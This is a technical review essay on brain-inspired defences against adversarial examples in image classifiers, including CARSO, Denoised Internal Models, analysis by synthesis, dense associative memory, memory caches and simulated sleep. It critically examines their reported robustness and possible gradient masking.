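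The proportion of altered pictures depended on the dataset. It was 50% for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", and 15% for CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. For TinyImageNet-200, which has larger pictures and 200 classes, it was 1%, or about ten pictures in a batch of 1,024. All the alterations targeted the classifier alone, so the purifier was never trained on attacks against the complete system.

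A variational autoencoder was an old-fashioned choice for CARSO's purifier, since diffusion models generate better images. Ballarin and colleagues attribute part of CARSO's loss of clean accuracy to the purifier's imperfect reconstructions. They chose the autoencoder because an attacker can compute its exact gradient, so the purifier is less likely to obscure the direction of attack. Designers rarely accept a weaker model to make their defence easier to test. But the gradient must also pass through the formula that combines the eight sets of scores.

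### Eight answers into one

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. In Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, the two common ways to combine several predictions are to average the probabilities and to average the logits. CARSO does neither. If lᵢᵅ is the logit of class i for reconstruction α, the combined probability of class i is

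Pᵢ = (1/Z) · Πα exp( exp( lᵢᵅ ) )

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying exponentials amounts to adding what is inside them, so the winner is the class with the largest total

Sᵢ = Σα exp( lᵢᵅ )

Exponentials grow so fast that the largest logits dominate this total. In practice, the rule is close to choosing the class with the highest single logit across the eight reconstructions.

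Ballarin and colleagues wanted a rule that an attacker could not overturn by manipulating a few reconstructions, either by lowering the logit of the right class or by raising that of a wrong one. Their argument works for lowering. However low a logit l goes, exp(exp(l)) never falls below 1, so a single bad reconstruction cannot cancel the support that the right class gets from the others. Suppose there are two classes, of which class 1 is right, and three reconstructions, two with logits (3, 0) and one with logits (l, 0). If the rule averages logits, an attacker who pushes l below −6 makes class 2 win. Under CARSO's rule, class 1 keeps a total of at least 40.2, against 3 for class 2.

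The argument fails for raising. Ballarin and colleagues reason that dividing by Z holds back an inflated logit, but Z is the same for every class and cannot change which one wins. Take three reconstructions with logits (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4):

S₁ = e³ + e³ + e⁰ ≈ 20.1 + 20.1 + 1 = 41.2

S₂ = e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁴ ≈ 1 + 1 + 54.6 = 56.6

CARSO's rule picks class 2. Averaging the logits picks class 1, with a mean of 2 against 1.33 for class 2. Averaging the probabilities also picks class 1, by 64% to 36%, as does a majority vote.

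Only CARSO's rule lets one confident reconstruction outweigh the other two, and the effect grows with the number of reconstructions. If seven of eight reconstructions have logits (3, 0) and the eighth has a logit of 0 for class 1, an attacker who controls only the eighth's class 2 logit can win by raising it to about 4.9. If the logits were averaged, the attacker would need more than 21. If the probabilities were averaged, the attacker could not win, because each reconstruction contributes at most one eighth of the total.

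The rule is also sensitive to adding the same number to all the logits of one reconstruction, which leaves its probabilities unchanged but changes its weight in the sum. In the example above, replacing (0, 4) with (0, 3) makes class 1 win, while replacing it with (1, 4) makes class 2 win, even though (0, 3) and (1, 4) give the same probabilities.

The stated reason for preferring the rule covers only half of what an attacker might do, and the rule is weaker than the alternatives against the other half. This doesn't prove that CARSO is easy to attack, since an attacker may be unable to move one reconstruction's logits so precisely.

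### The reported results

Ballarin and colleagues tested the classifier on its own against the standard version of AutoAttack, and CARSO against the version for randomised defences, both at 8/255. The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, give the proportion of correctly classified clean images that the model misclassified after the attack.

| Data set | Classifier alone: clean | Classifier alone: robust | CARSO: clean | CARSO: robust | Spoiled, classifier alone | Spoiled, CARSO |
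|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 86.86% | 76.13% | 26.5% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 68.06% | 66.65% | 46.9% | 2.1% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 65.19% | 31.30% | 56.32% | 53.56% | 52.0% | 4.9% |

CARSO loses between 5 and 9 percentage points of clean accuracy and gains 8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 27 on CIFAR-100 and 22 on TinyImageNet. The pattern also appeared with weaker classifiers. On CIFAR-100, CARSO raised the robust accuracy of one such classifier from 32.06% to 55.80%, with a clean accuracy of 57.23%. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also ran a longer PGD attack, with 200 steps and 20 gradients averaged at each step. CARSO's robust accuracy was 76.89% under this attack, slightly higher than under AutoAttack, so they kept the AutoAttack figure.

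On CIFAR-100, an attack with full knowledge of CARSO lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points, while the classifier alone lost nearly 35. CARSO's drop is remarkably small. With 100 classes there are usually more wrong answers similar to the right one than with ten, and the classifier alone loses more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A perfect purifier would lose no accuracy under attack, so the result is possible, but an attack that fails for technical reasons would produce the same numbers.

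### Whether the attacks worked

The best evidence on this comes from Ballarin and colleagues themselves, who repeated the test with other ways of combining the eight answers but changed nothing else in CARSO.

| Rule for combining the answers | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the logits | 86.88% | 0.86% | 68.08% | 4.36% |
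| Average the probabilities | 86.88% | 0.92% | 68.07% | 4.39% |
| Majority vote | 86.91% | 86.02% | 68.05% | 66.98% |
| CARSO's rule | 86.86% | 76.13% | 68.06% | 66.65% |

With ordinary averaging, CARSO has almost no robustness and does far worse than the classifier alone, even though the purifier and its reconstructions are unchanged. Ballarin and colleagues conclude that their rule is central to the defence. But the table is also consistent with all four versions being about equally weak and the attack working properly only on the two that use averaging.

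The results for majority voting show how this could happen. A vote count, like rounding, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Over 99% of the gradients that AutoAttack computed were zero or not valid numbers, and the researchers rightly call the resulting robust accuracy untrustworthy. But the accuracy they reject on CIFAR-100 is 66.98%, only a third of a percentage point higher than the accuracy they report for their own rule.

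CARSO's rule has a usable gradient in theory, but computers may be unable to represent it. Suppose that all eight reconstructions have logits (3, 0), so the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 95% each time. Then S₁ is 160.7 and S₂ is 8, and the rule gives class 2 a probability of e^(−152.7), or about 10⁻⁶⁶. The usual 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero too. This is the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in PGD. AutoAttack's second loss avoids this problem only if it receives the totals S₁ and S₂. If it received probabilities already rounded to 1 and 0, its gradient would also be zero.

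AutoAttack's built-in checks raised no warning for CARSO's own rule, which is some evidence against a complete failure of this kind. The gradients probably did not vanish on most pictures, but they could still have given a poor direction for the attack. The rule gives most weight to the most confident reconstruction, and a different reconstruction may be the most confident in each random draw, so averaging over twenty draws might not produce a good direction.

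The rule might also work for a genuine reason. If the classifier is usually more confident when it labels a reconstruction correctly than when it mislabels one, a rule that favours the most confident answer will tend to favour the correct one. However, an attacker can aim for confident mistakes, and the attacks on the averaging versions easily produced mistakes.

To distinguish these explanations, someone could run CARSO with its original rule on the pictures altered to attack the averaging versions, and count how many still fool it. Ballarin and colleagues report no such test. The attacks on the averaging versions succeeded on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures. If an altered picture makes the same wrong class outscore the right class in all eight reconstructions, the right class loses under every rule in the table. On clean pictures, the four rules have almost identical accuracies, which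 suggests that the eight reconstructions rarely lead to different labels. If they agree as often on altered pictures, the choice of rule can hardly matter, and CARSO's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be close to 1%.

The same idea leads to an adaptive attack, a version of BPDA in which the attacker uses CARSO's rule to compute the answer but a plain average to compute the gradient.

Ballarin and colleagues looked for gradient masking by raising the budget to 0.95. An attacker can then set any pixel to any value between 0.05 and 0.95, and so can replace a picture of a horse with a slightly duller picture of a ship. Robust accuracy should therefore be zero. It was 4.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 0.0% on TinyImageNet. The researchers required only that it fall below chance, which is 10%, 1% and 0.5% respectively, and the CIFAR-100 figure equals chance. The 4.7% is a mild warning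 sign, because the attack failed on some pictures where success was certainly possible.

The check at a budget of 0.95 rules out some gross errors, such as a bug that leaves the image unaltered, but it is weak evidence that the gradients are useful at the usual budget of 8/255. AutoAttack starts its searches from a random point within the budget, and at 0.95 the random start alone obscures most of a small image with noise, so even an attack with useless gradients would probably pass. A more informative test would be to raise the budget gradually, from 8/255 to 16/255 and upwards, and see whether accuracy falls steadily.

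CARSO was also tested only against attacks that use gradients. The classifier alone was tested against all four parts of standard AutoAttack, including the gradient-free Square Attack, but the version for randomised defences, which was used on CARSO, omits Square Attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tests a diffusion purifier called DiffPure against Square Attack separately, as a more direct check for gradient masking. DiffPure did better against Square Attack than against full AutoAttack, as a defence with useful gradients should. This test isn't sufficient either, since later attacks showed that earlier tests had greatly overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. But it would be easy to run on CARSO. It should preferably use the totals Sᵢ, because rounded probabilities would also leave a random search without guidance.

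Ballarin and colleagues got another odd result when they removed adversarial training from parts of the system. CARSO uses its classifier twice, once to process the received image and once to label the reconstructions, so they could train the two copies differently. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Classifier that reads the picture | Classifier that labels the reconstructions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet-200 |
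|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.14% / 70.70% | 43.95% / 40.32% | not reported |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 88.92% / 79.75% | 68.76% / 67.16% | 56.77% / 52.81% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 86.86% / 76.13% | 68.06% / 66.65% | 56.32% / 53.56% |

With two ordinary classifiers, CARSO reached a robust accuracy of 70.70% on CIFAR-10, higher than the adversarially trained classifier achieved alone. AutoAttack normally reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about zero, but CARSO's purifier had trained on adversarial examples, so the system had some preparation. It is harder to explain why, in the next row, using an ordinary classifier to read the picture made CARSO more robust on both CIFAR data sets. Small perturbations change the activations of an ordinary classifier far more than those of a robust one, so an attacker ought to have more control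 over what the purifier receives. Large changes in the activations might also make an attack easier for the purifier to recognise, but a working white-box attack should find changes that the purifier does not recognise.

Ballarin and colleagues kept adversarial training for both copies because it gave the best robust accuracy on TinyImageNet, which most resembles larger data sets, and because every such robust accuracy figure is only an upper bound. This caution is sensible and also applies to the main results.

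*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the method in 2025, after peer review, as *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness*. Reviewers do not usually rerun a paper's attacks, and no independent test of CARSO seems to have been published. Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi have put their trained models online, so outsiders could run such a test. Until somebody does, it would be unwise to treat 76.13% or 66.65% as reliable measures of CARSO's robustness.

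### From cognitive neuroscience to first principles

In the abstract of the 2023 version, the researchers said that "cues from cognitive neuroscience" had inspired CARSO, but did not name the cues. By May 2024 they had dropped the phrase, though they kept the word "recall" in the method's name. The later versions, including the journal paper, offer "a first-principles justification" instead.

The new justification starts from the way a tiny change to the picture, in a successful attack, grows as it passes through the classifier's layers until it is large enough to change the label. Ballarin and colleagues speculate that the activations at every layer together record this growth and describe it more fully than the picture alone does. A purifier that learns from this record might undo the attack.

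The activations cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself, because the classifier computes them from the picture alone, but they may present some of that information in a more convenient form. One could test this by training a second purifier that receives the picture's pixels directly and comparing the two under the same attacks. No published experiment has done so, so it is unknown whether working from the internal representation, the feature of CARSO that most resembles recall, helps at all, though it is clearly not enough when used with ordinary averaging.

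The titles changed along with the motivation. The 2024 title named adversarial training and purification as the method's ingredients, and later titles added aggregation, the combining of the eight answers. That fits the experiments, in which the combining rule makes the difference between 1% and 76%, though nothing in the rule comes from research on memory.

The researchers named no particular finding about memory in the abstract and later offered a different rationale, so any comparison with the brain has to start from what the algorithm does. The change in rationale doesn't show where the idea came from, and a defence may work whatever inspired it.

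### How CARSO differs from recall

In studies of pattern completion, the cue is incomplete. The mice in the pool had lost most of their landmarks, but the rest were in their usual places. CARSO receives activations from a complete picture that the attacker has altered to do the most damage. It has to ignore false information, and human recall is not especially good at that. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question said that the cars "smashed" into each other than when it said "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more than twice as likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none. If the analogy with constructive memory were close, one might expect false information to mislead a defence based on it too.

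A person who recalls an event has a memory of it, which the brain is thought to store in a group of neurons called an engram. CARSO stores only the purifier's weights, not individual pictures, and the picture it "recalls" may be one it has never processed. This looks more like imagination guided by general knowledge. Schacter's account treats remembering and imagining as closely related, which gives the analogy some support, but pattern completion in the hippocampus is a theory about restoring particular stored patterns.

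The brain and the purifier also learn differently. A person can remember an event after one experience, whereas the purifier goes through its training pictures 200 times or more. Each time, the loss compares the purifier's output with the correct clean picture, but the brain has no clean original to check its reconstructions against.

CARSO uses the same classifier for the received picture and the reconstructions, much as some neurons respond both to seeing and to imagining. This is probably the closest match, but experiments with separately trained copies suggest that CARSO doesn't need a shared classifier. Two differently trained classifiers did better than a shared one on both CIFAR data sets and slightly worse on TinyImageNet. CARSO also differs from mental imagery in that it generates an actual picture and sends it through the classifier from the first layer. In mental imagery, activity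 spreads from later areas of the brain back towards earlier ones, and no known pathway projects the result onto the retina.

Human recollections vary from one occasion to the next, so the random element in CARSO seems natural enough. There is also some evidence that combining several attempts can help people. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that when people guessed the answer to a factual question twice, the average was more accurate than either guess alone. But that benefit came from plain averaging, and CARSO had almost no robustness when it used plain averaging.

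People resist ordinary adversarial examples without training on them. CARSO relies on a classifier trained on adversarial examples and a purifier trained on more of them. Even in the version with two ordinary classifiers, the purifier was still trained on adversarial examples. Ballarin and colleagues report no version in which both parts were trained without adversarial examples, so their experiments cannot show whether recall alone gives any protection.

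## Memory traces, stored examples and sleep

CARSO keeps no record of any particular picture, but other defences borrow from the way brains store memories. Some give each class its own memory trace, some compare each new picture with stored examples, and one puts the network through simulated sleep. Most date from 2017 to 2021, and their designers tested them on handwritten digits or with attacks that researchers now consider weak. The robust accuracies are therefore mainly of historical interest, but some papers tested the parts of a defence separately, which shows how much the borrowed idea contributed.

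### Engrams

The German biologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" in 1904 for the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. Neuroscientists now use it for the group of neurons whose activity stores a memory and whose reactivation brings it back. The best evidence comes from mice. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory modified mice so that the hippocampal neurons active while they were shocked in one cage became sensitive to light. When the laboratory later shone light on those neurons in a cage the mice had no reason to fear, the mice froze in fear. A year later the same laboratory took neurons that had been active in a harmless cage and reactivated them while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice then froze in the harmless cage, although they had never been shocked there.

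In 2014 Hong Xie, Ji-Song Guan and colleagues looked for similar traces in the cortex. They engineered mice whose neurons glowed when a gene linked to recent activity switched on, and followed thousands of neurons for two months. In layer 2, near the surface of the cortex, small, largely separate groups of neurons responded to particular surroundings. The groups' responses grew over several days of training and were still there a month later.

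Xie and Guan later worked on a defence based on these findings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Denoised Internal Models* that the primary visual cortex, V1, contains a separate generative model for each kind of thing a person knows. The evidence for this is thin. The light experiments were done in the hippocampus, not V1. Liu and colleagues also cite a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it was in the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus. The layer 2 neurons responded to surroundings, not categories of object. None of these experiments shows that a group of neurons can generate a picture.

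### One autoencoder for each class

Denoised Internal Models (DIM) has two stages. A denoiser first cleans the picture, which Liu and colleagues compare to the work of the thalamus. Ten autoencoders, one for each digit, then process the result. Each learns to reproduce pictures of its own digit and to return a black picture for all others, much as an engram responds only to its own memory.

The denoiser D learns to recover a clean picture x from a copy with random noise η added:

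L_D = E[ ‖x − D(x + η)‖² ]

The autoencoder for class i, written Fᵢ, has the loss

Lᵢ = E[ ‖Fᵢ(x + η) − x · Iᵢ(x)‖² ]

where Iᵢ(x) is 1 if x belongs to class i and 0 if it does not. (The published definition gives 0 in both cases, evidently a misprint, since it would train every autoencoder to return a black picture for every input.) To label a picture, the system computes the brightness of each output relative to that of the denoised picture,

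sᵢ = ‖Fᵢ(D(x))‖₁ / ‖D(x)‖₁

and picks the class with the highest score. The denominator is the same for all ten classes, so the brightest output wins. Nothing in this rule checks that the output resembles the input. If an altered 3 makes the autoencoder for 8s produce a bright 8, the answer is "8".

Unlike CARSO, DIM trains without adversarial examples. But it does train with heavy random noise, which shifts each pixel by up to 0.5 and also raises or lowers about one pixel in six by 1.

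The comparison with the thalamus is loose, and Liu and colleagues claim only a functional analogy. The relay station in the thalamus has separate layers for motion and for colour and fine detail, and it receives heavy feedback from V1. DIM's denoiser compresses 784 pixel values into 70 numbers and expands them again. It has no separate channels and receives no feedback from the autoencoders.

### Results over 42 attacks

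Liu and colleagues tested DIM on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, using 42 attacks from the Foolbox software library. They also tested a version that binarises the picture before and after the denoiser, setting every pixel below 0.5 to black and the rest to white. They compared DIM with ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and an earlier defence called analysis by synthesis (ABS), discussed below.

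The table gives the percentage of digits still classified correctly after every attack of one type, so a digit counts as a failure if any of those attacks succeeds. The attack budgets are 0.3 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2, 8 in ℓ1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and 12 pixels in ℓ0. The ℓ∞ budget is about 77/255, which is usual for MNIST because its digits are almost pure black and white.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
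|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99% | 0% | 9% | 11% | 25% |
| Ordinary network, binarised | 99% | 69% | 7% | 4% | 43% |
| Adversarially trained (ℓ∞) | 99% | 93% | 41% | 16% | 2% |
| ABS | 99% | 3% | 83% | 89% | 76% |
| ABS, binarised | 99% | 82% | 41% | 47% | 82% |
| DIM | 96% | 8% | 66% | 65% | 59% |
| DIM, binarised | 96% | 78% | 45% | 65% | 53% |

Liu and colleagues claim the best overall robustness for binarised DIM because its lowest score, 45%, is higher than any other model's. Binarised ABS comes close, with a lowest score of 41%, and does better than binarised DIM in ℓ∞ and ℓ0 but worse in ℓ2 and ℓ1. An attacker who could choose among the four budgets for each picture would succeed at least as often as the most successful type of attack, so binarised DIM would be at most 45% accurate against such an attacker.

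The 42 attacks are also a weaker test than their number suggests, because more than half only blur the picture, invert it, lower its contrast or add random noise. Even the ordinary network kept 98% or 99% accuracy under all such attacks with an ℓ2 budget. The results depend on the about fifteen attacks that search for a harmful change.

### What did the work in DIM

Within the ℓ∞ budget, nearly all the robustness comes from binarising. It raises DIM's score from 8% to 78%, and that of an ordinary network with no denoiser or autoencoders from 0% to 69%.

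If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, and binarising restores both exactly. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, mostly at the edges of pen strokes, can cross the threshold. The method would not work for photographs, which are full of such intermediate values.

Binarising weakens the defence against ℓ2 attacks, where DIM falls from 66% to 45%. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels. The system turns a black pixel white once it is raised to 0.5, so a budget of 1.5 can flip nine pixels (0.5 × √9 = 1.5). Without binarising, the same budget could turn only two black pixels fully white.

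Liu and colleagues also removed parts of DIM one at a time. In the versions with a shared encoder, one network compresses the picture for all ten classes, and ten separate decoders produce the outputs.

| Version | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, no denoiser | 2% | 52% | 61% | 54% |
| Ten autoencoders, no denoiser | 0% | 51% | 57% | 50% |
| Shared encoder and denoiser | 6% | 65% | 65% | 58% |
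| Ten autoencoders and denoiser (full DIM) | 8% | 66% | 65% | 59% |

Separate autoencoders, the part closest to separate engrams, raise accuracy under most single attacks, for example from 49% to 70% under ℓ∞ PGD without the denoiser. But they make almost no difference when the attacks are combined, although Liu and colleagues conclude that they generally help. The denoiser raises accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points in the version with ten autoencoders, and by 4 to 13 in the version with a shared encoder.

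Even the simplest version is much more robust in ℓ2 than the ordinary network (52% against 9%). This may be because it still has a decoder for each class, or because it was trained on heavy noise and the ordinary network was not. The experiments cannot separate the two effects. An ordinary network trained on the same noise would have been a useful control.

The individual ℓ∞ attacks on DIM without binarising give another reason for caution. PGD left its accuracy at 85%, and three other gradient-based attacks left it between 78% and 89%. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a picture that the system already mislabels and follows the boundary between labels back towards the original, reduced it to 9%. The other attacks had therefore missed many adversarial examples. For the binarised version, Liu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a smooth curve so that the attacks had a gradient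 to follow, which is sound practice, but they did not design an attack on the brightness rule itself.

### Analysis by synthesis

Three years earlier, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had arrived at a similar design without referring to engrams. They began with the meaningless patterns that ordinary networks label with confidence. They reasoned that a model that has learned what each class looks like should detect that such a pattern fits none of them. The name of their method, "analysis by synthesis", comes from an old idea in the study of perception, that people identify something by working out what could have produced it.

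ABS trains one variational autoencoder per digit and asks how well each can reproduce the picture. It uses Bayes' rule, p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y), which turns the probability of the picture given a class into the probability of the class given the picture. An encoder would be a neural network that an attacker could fool, so ABS does without one at test time. For each class y it searches for the code z that maximises

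ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −KL( N(z, σ) ‖ N(0, 1) ) − ‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2σ² ] + C

where G_y(z) is the digit that the decoder draws from z, σ is a fixed width and C is a constant. The first term penalises unusual codes, and the second penalises differences between the drawing and the picture. The search tries 8,000 random codes per class, 80,000 in all, and improves the best one for each class in 50 gradient steps. According to Liu and colleagues, labelling one picture can take several seconds.

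ABS compares its drawings with the input, which DIM does not do, so we can estimate how large a successful change must be. For example, the closest 7 the model can draw might be at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from the picture, and the closest 1 at a distance of 5. A change of size ε can increase the first distance by at most ε and reduce the second by at most ε. If we ignore the penalty on codes, the model will therefore still classify the picture as a 7 after any change smaller than (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average safe distance of 0.69 for ABS. This figure assumes that the search always finds the best code, so it is not quite a guarantee.

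Schott and colleagues also attacked ABS, whose search blocks ordinary gradients. They estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need no gradients, and designed an attack that moves the picture in small steps towards the best drawing from a wrong class. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, ABS kept 80% accuracy, compared with 8% for an ordinary network and 35% for an adversarially trained one. Many of the successful adversarial examples looked partway between two digits. The team still warned that the missing gradients might have given ABS an unfair advantage.

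Under ℓ∞ attacks, ABS and DIM behaved almost identically. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, ABS kept 8% accuracy, or 77% after binarising its inputs, while an ordinary network with binarised inputs reached 64%. Schott and colleagues noted this and argued that adversarial training, at 88%, was not much better than binarising on MNIST.

ABS did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary experiment, it correctly labelled only 54% of the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10 before any attack. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) describes another group that struggled to train an accurate classifier of this type on CIFAR-10 and used a two-class version instead. The paper also warns that success on MNIST often does not carry over to other data. DIM's designers tested it only on MNIST.

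### Dense associative memory

The toy network in the previous section, which restored a pattern over six neurons, is a small Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, who described the type in 1982. Each state of such a network has an energy, and the neurons switch one at a time in whichever direction lowers it, until the network settles. In a dense associative memory, the energy is

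E(x) = −Σ_μ F( Σᵢ ξᵢ^μ xᵢ )

where ξ^μ is stored pattern number μ, the inner sum is its overlap with the current state x, and F raises the overlap to the power n. The classical Hopfield network has n = 2.

A higher power n lets the best match dominate. Suppose a network of 100 neurons is in the state of one stored pattern, so that pattern's overlap is 100, and 100 unrelated patterns each have an overlap of 10. With n = 2, the match contributes 10,000 and the other patterns together contribute as much, so they can easily disturb it. With n = 4, the match contributes 100 million and the others together only 1 million. A network with a higher power can therefore store many more patterns.

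*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) applied this to classification. The network has 784 neurons for the pixels, 10 for the classes and 2,000 stored patterns, which it learns from labelled digits. For each class, it compares the energy with that class neuron on and off, using a version of F that is zero for negative overlaps. When n is 2 or 3, the learned patterns are fragments useful for several digits, but when n is 20 or 30, most resemble a whole digit, though they aren't copies of any one training picture. Psychologists make a similar distinction between recognising things by their features and by comparison with a typical example, or prototype. The error on clean digits stayed between 1.4% and 1.8% for all these values of n.

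To test robustness, Krotov and Hopfield changed each of 10,000 test digits step by step towards the network's second-ranked label, and stopped just after the label changed. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the pictures made this way using networks with n = 2 or 3. It also did not confidently label meaningless patterns that those networks labelled with near certainty. But these were transfer attacks from very different networks. When the attack used the n = 30 network's own gradients, the network's error rate was about 99%.

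That figure alone does not show weakness, because the attack had no budget and continued until it succeeded. Krotov and Hopfield argue that the test is how the altered image looks. With n = 2 it looked like the original digit with some speckle, and with n = 30 it looked like a blend of two digits, which a person might also hesitate to classify. They showed examples but did not ask viewers to judge them, report perturbation sizes or search for the smallest change that would work. The experiment therefore does not fully support the title's claim of robustness. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still lists the connection between prototypes and resistance to adversarial examples as future work.

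Recent research has returned to the original purpose of these networks, retrieving stored patterns. *Adaptive Hopfield Network* (2025) derives the best way to measure similarity when a cue is noisy, partly hidden or biased, none of which involves an attacker. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, does include one, who may flip a fraction ρ of the neurons during each full round of updates. If the patterns are sufficiently distinct and the network starts close enough to the right one, he concludes that retrieval succeeds as long as

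ρ < ½ · ( 1/n − 2(n − 1)p / N^(n−1) )

where N is the number of neurons and p the number of patterns. With 100 neurons, 100 patterns and n = 3, the limit is about 14 flips per round.

The outline of the proof seems to support something weaker. In each round, the network corrects at least a fraction α of its errors, where α is the expression in brackets, while the attacker adds ρN new ones. The bound on the errors therefore levels off at ρN/α instead of reaching zero. With 10 flips per round in the same example, up to 34 of the 100 neurons could stay wrong. The limit on flips per round also falls as n rises, to below 2% of the neurons at n = 30, the setting that did best in Krotov and Hopfield's transfer test. Gaikwad describes his bound as conservative, so real networks may tolerate more. The bound applies to the recovery of stored patterns, not the labelling of new pictures.

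### A cache of remembered pictures

A defence can also store the training examples themselves. The simplest such classifier gives a new picture the label of the nearest stored one. In tests by Schott and colleagues, this kept 53% accuracy on digits at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, more than six times the ordinary network's figure. A small change to a picture can change its distance from the stored examples only slightly, for the same reason as in ABS. But distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so researchers compare the activations of a trained network instead.

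Orhan and Lake (2019), in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, based a defence on episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. People usually recognise both that an object is a mug and whether they have seen that particular mug before. They can also remember thousands of pictures after seeing each one once. A standard classifier has no explicit record of the particular images it has seen.

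Their system stores a key for each of the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The key μₖ of picture k is the list of activations it produces in one of the higher layers of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. For a new picture x with key φ(x), the system weights each stored picture by similarity and averages the labels:

σₖ = exp( θ · φ(x)ᵀμₖ )

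p(y | x) = Σₖ vₖσₖ / Σₖ σₖ

Here vₖ is 1 if picture k belongs to class y and 0 otherwise, and a larger θ gives more weight to the closest matches. For example, with θ = 20, a stored cat picture with a similarity of 0.9 outweighs two stored dog pictures with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, and the probability of "cat" is 87%.

Orhan and Lake used a ten-step PGD attack that aimed at a chosen wrong class. It could change each pixel value by at most 6% of the picture's largest value, or up to about 15/255. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the ResNet-50 but not what is in the memory. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows neither and builds the perturbations on a smaller network. "Shape-trained" refers to a ResNet-50 that was also trained on photographs repainted in other styles, which makes texture a less reliable clue.

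| Model | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | – | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with memory | 64.1% | 17.0% | 55.2% | 0.1% |
| Shape-trained ResNet-50 | 76.6% | – | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Shape-trained with memory | 69.5% | 33.6% | 63.2% | 0.1% |

The memory gives no protection against an attacker who knows the whole system. The attack leaves the stored keys intact, but an ordinary network computes the key of the new picture, and the attacker can move that key close to the stored keys of another class. In the black-box setting, the systems with a memory did worse than the same networks without one.

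The memory helps only in the grey-box setting, and the comparison there exaggerates its benefit. Orhan and Lake compare its 17.0% accuracy with the plain ResNet-50's 0.0%, but the attack targeted the ResNet-50 directly and reached the memory only by transfer. Part of the gain may come from using an earlier layer of the network, in which case any classifier attached to that layer might share it. Testing a simple classifier on the same activations, without stored pictures, would check this.

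The number of stored pictures mattered somewhat. When the system used only the 50 closest matches, grey-box accuracy fell from 18.1% to 14.3% after the researchers merged similar keys until an eighth of them remained. Orhan and Lake also cite earlier work by Abhimanyu Dubey and colleagues, in which databases of up to 50 billion pictures protected better than smaller ones, again only against attackers with incomplete knowledge.

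One version of the memory, which used the probabilities that the ResNet-50 assigned to the 1,000 classes as keys, did appear to withstand white-box attacks. PGD mostly failed against it, but the grey-box examples fooled it easily. Orhan and Lake correctly attributed this result to gradient masking. White-box attacks became much easier when they used the raw scores as keys instead.

### Simulated sleep

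Brains also change memories when no new information is coming in. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal neurons that had fired together while rats explored a space tended to fire together again when the rats slept. In *Replay in Deep Learning*, Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) define replay as the reactivation of patterns similar to those of past waking experience, and describe its supposed role in forming and strengthening memories. Sleep may also help people extract the gist of what they have learned. In one experiment, people who slept after exploring a virtual maze had a better grasp of its overall layout.

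Researchers hope that a network that has extracted the gist of its training pictures will depend less on the details that attackers exploit. But gist can also mislead people. In 2009 Jessica Payne, Daniel Schacter and colleagues used word lists like the one with "bed", "rest" and "dream" and found that people who had slept were more likely to recall words that were not on the lists.

Krishnan, Tadros and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically inspired sleep algorithm for artificial neural networks*, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

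1. Train an ordinary network in the usual way, then convert it into a spiking network, whose units send brief all-or-nothing pulses as neurons do.
2. Run the spiking network without labels for a while. A connection becomes stronger if the sending unit fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after.
3. Convert the network back, with its altered weights, and use it as a normal classifier.

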